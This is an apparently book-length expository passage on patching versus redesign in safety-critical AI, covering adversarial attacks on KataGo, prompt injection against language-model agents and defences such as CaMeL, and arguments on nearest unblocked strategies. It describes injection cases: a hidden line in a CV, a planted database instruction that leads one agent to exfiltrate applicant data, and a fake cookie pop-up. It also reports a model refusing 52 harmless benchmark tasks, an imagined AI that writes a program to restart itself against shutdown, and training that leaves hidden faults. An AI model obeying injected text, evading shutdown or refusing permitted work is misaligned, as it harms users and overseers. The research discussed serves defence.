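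A car that relies on human help must know when to ask for it, which raises the recognition problem again because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Staffing is a separate weakness, because a fallback that works well when cars need help independently can fail when many need it at once. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each needed one minute of help every five hours, an average of ten assistants would be busy at a time. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and each car needed a minute of help every five minutes, the average would rise to 600.

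### Continual redesign

Dietterich argues more broadly that the design of a safety-critical system is never finished, because new situations can always arise. He wants an "outer loop" around the system, in which people and software detect new situations, collect data on them, retrain the system and revalidate it. The repair could range from simple retraining to a redesign of the whole system. He would let the system make some changes itself, such as marking a new hazard for its route planner to avoid.

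Dietterich recommends keeping the whole design process "on standby" so that it can resume when conditions change. He calls a system maintained this way "poised to adapt", a phrase from the safety researcher David Woods. For a collision-avoidance system, this would mean keeping the encounter models and simulations in working order and the reasons for past decisions on record. The engineers who maintained TCAS had lost some of those reasons, which made it harder to patch or replace the system.

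Frequent redesign makes it harder to collect evidence about any one version. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets new software every month covers about nine million miles on each version. Even with no failures, those miles can show only that the version probably fails less than once per three million miles. To support a stronger claim, the company has to use simulation, evidence from earlier versions or proofs about parts of the design, or else release new versions less often.

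## Go programs and opponents that search for weaknesses

A failure rate measured over ordinary trips applies only when nobody is trying to cause failures. An adaptive adversary studies the current version of a system and looks for inputs that make it fail. The board game Go is good for studying such adversaries because nobody can dispute who won and researchers can easily run thousands of games.

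In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than people. Its developer, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are best and how likely each player is to win. KataGo then searches by trying the promising moves, using the network to judge the positions that follow, and revising the first estimates. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

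KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network plays better with search than alone, so training the network to predict the moves the search picked makes the network stronger. Search with the improved network is then stronger too, and the cycle repeats.

Search can correct a network's error only by reaching a position that the network evaluates correctly. If the network evaluates a fight wrongly until just before the final capture, the search has to extend nearly to that capture to correct the error.

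### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. The researchers needed to run that network on positions of their choice but didn't need to see its weights.

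One early attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. The researchers blocked it with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own territory, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. This patch worked because the program can check exactly when the rule applies.

The attacker then found a weakness that nobody could fix with a line of code. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, around a few of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. Suppose KataGo needs three moves to capture the stones inside, and the attacker needs at least six to capture the ring. KataGo can safely play elsewhere for a move or two. But its network rates the ring as safe, so it keeps playing elsewhere until the attacker can capture first, and KataGo loses the whole ring.

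This attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at ten million, after training with about a tenth of the computing used to train KataGo. Even so, amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

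Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier account of KataGo's development, listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of superhuman programs. The attack showed that an opponent could create positions that exposed such a weakness in nearly every game.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of patch and one rebuild. They trained new attackers against each defended program and gave every attacker 600 visits per move. The table's last column compares each attacker's total training with that of the program it attacked.

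| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
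| | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Hand-written examples

KataGo's developer made the first patch in December 2022, when he set 0.08 percent of the program's practice games to begin from positions that people had created by hand to show the ring attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variations.

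This worked very well against the old attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against it. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47 percent of games even when the network used 4,096 visits of search. Later networks had more than twice as much practice with the hand-written positions, and newer attackers beat them more often. Those attackers had also had more training, so the results don't show that the extra practice made KataGo worse.

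The "gift" attack exploits a different error. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, whereas the capture of a ring can be many moves away. More search therefore finds the gift mistake fairly easily and makes the attack much less effective.

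In February 2024 Wu added examples of the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. The May version had about 8,000 more GPU-days of training than the December version (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day), nearly all of it on ordinary games. The researchers trained their 2023 attacker for about 290 more GPU-days, and it won 56 percent of games against the May version at 65,536 visits.

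### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Repeated patching might eliminate any weaknesses that one round leaves. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and its attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18 percent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Nine rounds, including the attackers' training, added about 6,600 GPU-days to the original 21,700.

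Each new version of the Go program quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had trained on. It also still beat earlier attackers, because its training data kept examples from every round. The language models that lost earlier corrections after repeated edits were edited without examples of those corrections.

Even so, the ninth attacker beat the ninth defender in most games at 4,096 visits. Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position or the stones inside them. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one carried over poorly to the next.

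The researchers also trained a new attacker from an early version that had not yet learned about rings. The new attacker never played against the first eight defenders, but it developed its own ring attack. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' site, describes how it gets KataGo to space its stones in pairs, normally an efficient shape, which later join into a long ring. Against KataGo at 256 visits, it won over 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and further training didn't help. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

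The rounds of practice against attacks also made the network worse at Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66 percent of games against the version that had been through nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues had expected some decline because they gave the network far more practice against attacks than KataGo's developer had. In safety-critical use, a similar decline on ordinary cases might kill more people than the attacks would.

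Training attackers to find failures took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The researchers therefore suggest developing faster attack methods, so that a defender can learn from a larger and more varied collection of attacks. They think a large enough collection might protect a program fully, but nobody has shown how large it would have to be.

### Why patches help less against an opponent

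Suppose that rings come in 1,000 variations, KataGo misjudges all of them, and a patch corrects 990. Against players who stumble into rings by accident, KataGo now loses 99 percent fewer games to this weakness. An attacker only has to find one of the ten variations that remain. If it tries them in random order, the average number of tries is:

tries to find a weakness = (all variations + 1) ÷ (uncorrected variations + 1)

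This gives 1,001 ÷ 11, or 91 tries, so the patch has made the search for a weakness 91 times as long. With a single uncorrected variation left, the search takes about 500 tries. Once the attacker finds a variation that works, it can use it in every game, and the attack is as effective as it was before the patch. Real attackers don't search at random, and a trained one gets closer by learning from games it nearly won.

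The real number of variations is far larger than 1,000. Wu notes that even ordinary capturing races can differ in, among other things, how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large the enclosed spaces are, and whether three or four groups are involved. These differences combine into more cases than anyone could write down.

A person would see these variations as one weakness and fix it with one piece of advice, to capture the stones inside before the ring is in danger. The argument for class-level fixes in Chang and colleagues' model assumes that engineers can group failures and repair a whole group at once. The Go experiments show that a group can be obvious to the engineers and still not exist inside the network. Each round of training corrected the variation it used and, at best, some similar ones.

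### A new architecture with the old fault

KataGo's network, like most Go networks, is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge from local patterns whether a group is safe, and then fail on a ring that stretches across the board. This explanation seemed plausible because the attack also worked on several other superhuman programs, which almost certainly shared this design.

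Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, in which a single layer can carry information between any two points on the board. They trained a 16-layer network from scratch for 563 GPU-days on games it played against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. A ring attacker trained against it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and a human expert could copy the attack. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. That attacker otherwise plays so badly that any win is notable. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

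The rebuild seems to have lost an old patch too. Go programs used to mishandle a complicated opening called the "flying dagger", and KataGo's developer had corrected this by training it on hand-made positions. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness apparently came back in the transformer's game against the professional Ryan Li.

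This transformer was small and had about a fortieth of the training that the 2022 KataGo had received. Its attacker had more total training, although most of that came from learning to beat KataGo. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly. But their result is strong evidence that convolution alone doesn't cause the fault, so replacing it was not enough to fix the problem.

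### What might cause it

Wu had already given KataGo a way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, because a fight in one corner can depend on what happens in another. KataGo was still vulnerable, which is further evidence that layers seeing only part of the board aren't the whole problem.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a ring of stones, neither learns to defend one. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, adds that Go strategy itself might also be a cause.

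*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 study by Ju, Wu and colleagues, complicates this explanation. It compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The original attacker then played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. It succeeded in 70 percent of games against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one.

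Architecture evidently makes some difference, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's patched networks had also done well against the old attacker. The comparison is more informative about self-play, because the convolutional network was trained without it and the attack still worked most of the time. Self-play therefore can't be a necessary cause of the weakness.

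Wu's explanation fits both studies better. Ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games, whether between people or programs, so a network applies rules of thumb to them that work for other groups. One rule concerns "eyes", enclosed points that protect a group from capture. An eye usually fails if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it, but in a ring such an eye can be real. People can get this wrong at first too, but they usually understand once somebody explains it. A network seems to need examples of nearly every combination, and Wu says researchers don't know why it learns so differently.

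If he is right, a rebuild would have to change what the program learns from or how it evaluates a fight. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Nobody has yet shown that either would remove the weakness in Go.

A program could also prove the outcome of a fight instead of estimating it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on the full-size board that such solvers have solved. A solver works through every reply that could matter and ignores parts of the board that can't affect the result. It can ignore much less when a ring winds across half the board, so a proof could take too long to find during a game.

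### KataGo since 2024

Wu has continued to patch KataGo. Training to fix its blind spots was still under way in 2025, according to an entry on *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because the network will fail given a large enough ring and the right combination of factors.

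KataGo's architecture has also begun to change. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), KataGo's release notes from May, lists experimental support for training transformers. A full transformer network followed in the summer. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

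Ordinary fights are a weak test of whether the ring problem has gone, and tests against the old attackers don't settle it either. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, trained six defences and tested them against 432 versions of one attack. The versions that worked best against one defence often failed against others. To find out whether the new KataGo is safer, researchers would have to train attackers against it specifically, as they did against the earlier transformer.

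### Whether real users are opponents

However, hardly anyone who uses a safety-critical system wants it to fail. Patients don't choose their kidney function to fool a dosing program, and two airline crews on a collision course both want to avoid it. Without an opponent, a patch that corrects 99 percent of dangerous cases removes about 99 percent of the danger if those cases are equally common. Wu's patches are a success by that measure.

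The reply is convincing when nobody gains from a failure, and somewhat convincing when an attacker can't practise. The ring attack took millions of training steps against a copy of KataGo that anyone can download, whereas a hospital can limit how often an outsider queries its software. But secrecy gives less protection than it seems to. The attack also worked on Golaxy and FineArt, whose code isn't public. Once the researchers had found it, a person could learn to use it, and online players soon found their own variations even though they could gain only a win in a game.

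When a system checks insurance claims or screens luggage, some people have a reason to look for its weaknesses and can share what they find. This can also happen with a dosing program if patients who want more of an addictive drug learn which answers lead to a larger dose.

The attacks are relevant even to systems that face no opponent, because they expose mistakes that a person wouldn't make. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a well-chosen moment, could not consistently turn its losses into wins. None of their defended programs met this standard. In the ring attacks, an amateur could take over and save the game almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring.

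## Language-model agents: filtering hostile text or separating it from commands

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It reads email, searches files or sends messages by calling tools, which are functions its developers have given it. Finding the ring attack on KataGo took a specially trained opponent, but anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can expose an agent to hostile text. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, such as a request to send the latest invoices, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection.

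David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The same trick would be more dangerous in a hospital whose agent reads referral letters and can renew prescriptions.

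### Commands and data in one channel

Websites have long had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A site pasted whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs that text.

A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email reach it as one sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason and thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025. Developers can make a model less likely to follow hostile text, or redesign the agent so that following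 it does less harm.

### Training, detectors and warnings

Developers patch the problem in three main ways. They train models to give the user's instructions priority over instructions in a document. They add detectors, often separate models, that look for hostile text and block it. They also mark outside text as data in the prompt, or repeat the user's request after that text. Adaptive attackers have still succeeded against every leading model tested, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

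These patches greatly reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's filters cut the success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as handling email and making payments. Anthropic tested its models in a web browser against an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

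Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

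No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a good result, but by the 3/n rule attacks could still work in about 2 percent of similar scenarios. Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, 57.1 percent had succeeded by the 200th attempt with safeguards, and 78.6 percent without them.

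An attack that rarely works on any one hospital's agent can still succeed somewhere if the attacker tries many hospitals. If it has a 2 percent chance of working on each agent, an attacker who tries 50 hospitals has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting into at least one. This assumes that the chances are independent. If the hospitals all use the same model, a text that works on one may work on most.

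### Sending Bob a document

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed splitting the agent into two models. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A "quarantined" model reads outside text but can't call tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a gap they had found in this design and a system called CaMeL that fills it.

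Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with one of their examples. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form:

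```
notes   = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title   = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before the notes are read. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs them. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and values calculated from other values inherit their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy for `send_email` might allow known recipients who may read the attachment and require the user's approval for anyone else.

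Suppose that an attacker has edited the notes. Three attacks lead to different results:

- **A new command.** The notes now contain an order to delete every file. The quarantined model may follow it, but all it can do is return some text as a title or an address. The program has no deletion step, so the interpreter deletes nothing.
- **A false address.** The quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. This is the gap in the two-model design, because the program is still correct and would send the file to the attacker. In CaMeL, the policy stops the email or asks the user to approve the unfamiliar address.
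- **A false title.** The attacker replaces the title with that of a different document. If Bob may read that document too, the policy allows the email and Bob gets the wrong file.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can determine which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but it can't add a step. If the developers have written policies, the interpreter also enforces them on every tool call.

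This holds no matter how persuasive the hostile text is or which model reads it. Willison values that more than a high detection score, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Detectors have the same problem as KataGo's training against attacks, since an attacker needs only one variation that still works.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's output is true. If the hospital's agent summarises a referral letter for a doctor, hostile text in the letter could still make the summary leave out an allergy. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker may trick a user into entering a harmful one. They add that a program can leak a secret indirectly, for example by contacting a website as many times as the value of a confidential number.

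The software also has to be correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when outside text determines which branch of the code runs, and so label an untrusted value as trusted.

Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' plans include routine steps, such as closing a cookie pop-up if one appears. The researchers put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site of the attacker's choosing. The plan already included the click, so the attack did not break the design's guarantee. Extra checks, which compared the screen with the page's code or asked a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

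### Several agents working together

Protecting each agent separately doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

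The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted its summary, which included the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the system as a whole did something the user never asked for.

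The channel between agents had again mixed commands with data. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate fields for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is a class-level fix because it applies to every request one agent sends another, whatever the hostile text contains.

### Tasks that the redesign can't complete

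Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of AgentDojo's tasks in an early evaluation. Peters-Gill and colleagues later adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and compared five models with and without the design. They measured task completion without attacks, then made 949 attempted attacks on each version:

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks successful, no CaMeL | Attacks successful, CaMeL in each agent |
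|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks although they were harmless, perhaps because they looked like a security test. Its completion figures leave out these 52 tasks.

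With GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL stopped attacks that had worked more than a third of the time, but the agents then completed less than a third as many tasks. With GPT-5.5, no attack had succeeded without multi-CaMeL, so adding it only lowered task completion, by about 21 points. This comparison favours the patches, since newer models have had more training against such attacks. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger, adaptive attacks.

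The researchers found that completion tends to fall less for more capable models, though the pattern is uneven. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, multi-CaMeL lowered completion from 87.5 to 79.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 88.4 to 67.9 percent for Fable 5.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to finish its program before seeing any results. If a search shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. In the equipment tests, an agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for others instead. CaMeL's program might continue with the wrong data. This could happen without an attack, and it would be a serious regression in safety-critical use.

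Some requests don't fit the design. An agent can add the tasks in an email to a to-do list, because the program only needs to extract and save them. It can't safely carry out whatever the email asks, because the steps would then come from untrusted text.

Operating a computer is harder still, because the program has to anticipate what may appear on the screen. The programs in Foerster and colleagues' system averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers report that the system kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure falls to 28 percent.

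The extra computing was more modest. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a related Microsoft design, used 29.6 times as many. FIDES hides tool outputs from the planning model but calls that model again at every step, with the full history each time.

### Writing the policies

Someone also has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. Tallam and Miller expect that large organisations with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. XCON's programmers had the same trouble with knowledge scattered among their rules. A strict policy requires frequent user approval, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fatigue. Peters-Gill's and Foerster's groups ran their tests without policies, so their results don't account for the tasks that policies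 would block or the data leaks they would prevent.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call it governs, which may be at the end of a long task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs. In the paper's example, a security agent must have approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT converts the agent's program into a map of every path it could take. A model checker, software that searches such maps exhaustively, then looks for a path that skips the approval. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program.

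The same method can enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. A hospital could use it to require a pharmacist's approval on every path that changes a prescription. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it checks them as if a loop could repeat any number of times, including numbers that could never occur.

### Using both

Developers can combine the patches with a redesign. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft marks untrusted text, runs a detector called Prompt Shields, and has also developed FIDES. David C recommends putting the most effort into safeguards that don't depend on a language model, then into making attacks harder and monitoring for them. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

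The two approaches cover different failures. In the example with Bob, CaMeL is certain to prevent the deletion, but its policy allows the false title. A detector might notice the hostile text in the notes and prevent both. If the detector misses the text but CaMeL is also in place, the attacker can change a value in a fixed program but can't choose the agent's actions. A patch such as a detector is therefore more useful inside a separated design than the benchmark results suggest, because the benchmark counts hijacked actions but not false summaries.

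A developer can also restrict what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a letter from a stranger couldn't renew a prescription, but it could draft a request for a pharmacist to check.

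Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest controls for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or a payment. These would need the full checks and further approval. Changes within the user's own files would need confirmation if they depend on untrusted text, and reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, but the developers would have to classify every tool correctly. Treating every web page fetch as a harmless read would be a mistake, for example, because an agent that puts a patient's name in the page's address sends that name to whoever runs the site.

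## Training unwanted behaviour out of advanced AI models

Even when no outsider has written a prompt injection, an AI model can do something its developers don't want because it helps the model finish an ordinary task. Developers then patch the problem by training the model against that action or making the action harder to take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that such patches will fail as models become more capable.

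### The closest option still open

A program searching for the best way to reach a goal may find one that its developers dislike. If they forbid it, the search can move to the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, his article on the subject, imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin would make people happier. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan to give people heroin. With invented scores, the plans compare like this:

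| Plan | No patch | Penalty for heroin | Penalty for every banned drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and rubbish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Cocaine | 88 | 88 | −12 |
| A new drug, not yet banned | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Each patch blocks one plan, but the best remaining plan is nearly the same. In the article, the programmers then forbid the AI from forcing any mind-altering drug on people, paying others to do so, or persuading people to take drugs. The AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. Later it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit it.

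The argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. **Premise:** the system chooses actions by searching for whatever best meets some criterion.
2. **Premise:** the developers can't state exactly what they want, so the criterion differs from it.
3. **Premise:** the world offers too many similar actions for anyone to list all the bad ones.
4. **Conclusion:** when a patch forbids one bad action, the search will probably find another that scores nearly as well.
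5. **Premise:** a more capable system has more actions to choose from, so good behaviour after a patch may not last.
6. **Premise:** at some level of capability, the developers can no longer correct the system.
7. **Conclusion:** the failure that appears after that point stays unpatched, and it may be the worst one.

Yudkowsky gives examples where the argument doesn't apply. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and see that no other square is a near-substitute. Chess is far too big to check this way, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of good play.

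Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, agreed in the article's comments that such a design was doomed. He took this as a reason not to build systems that maximise a stated goal with some exceptions, and he expected sensible developers to avoid them anyway. Yudkowsky thought the alternatives would turn out to maximise something too. Nobody gives today's language models a goal as a formula, so whether the argument applies to them depends on how closely training makes them behave like systems that maximise one.

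### Why exceptions multiply

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a wider class of problems that simple fixes only move somewhere else. Sometimes this happens because almost any goal gives a system a reason for the unwanted behaviour. For example, an AI can achieve more if nobody switches it off, so if it is banned from deleting its shutdown code, it may write a second program that restarts it. In other cases the desired behaviour is too complicated for a short description, as when the aim is human happiness.

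The article also has an example from ordinary AI research. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which can also set it off. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to add exception after exception. A causal model, which represents what causes what, needs none. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each has a 1 percent chance of happening on a given night, and the alarm rings if either happens. When it rings:

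chance of a burglar = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001) ≈ 50 percent

If there was an earthquake, the alarm would have rung anyway, so the chance falls back to 1 percent. This exception follows from the structure, just as the 20 mg dose followed from adding clearances. The example therefore supports rebuilding if somebody finds the right structure, but Yudkowsky doubts that human values have a simple structure.

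### Failures that trial and error misses

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that engineers in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that humanity probably survives if this works for advanced AI, so most of the danger lies in cases where it doesn't. He wants safety researchers to concentrate on those cases.

Some failures could happen too fast to correct. If a model's abilities jump suddenly, the first version after the jump has to be safe. Other failures could be hidden. Wentworth compares AI training to a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers soon write programs that fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones, similarly removes the faults that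 people notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks, and reviewers notice 80 of these failures. Training removes 95 percent of failures of the kinds they notice and none of the others, so over another million tasks reviewers notice 4 failures and miss 20. The developer sees failures fall by 95 percent, but the real drop is 76 percent. The share of failures that reviewers miss rises from a fifth to five-sixths.

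People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage and never asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. He gives leaded petrol as a real example of slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm.

Wentworth's argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo, but researchers can sometimes use a weaker model to study a problem that seems untestable. Even if developers have only one chance with the first system able to cause a catastrophe, they might have learned a great deal from earlier systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and work carefully towards one that fully does. Even its author thinks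 trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to expect a sudden jump to human-level AI. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how this view led the company to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, at first. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

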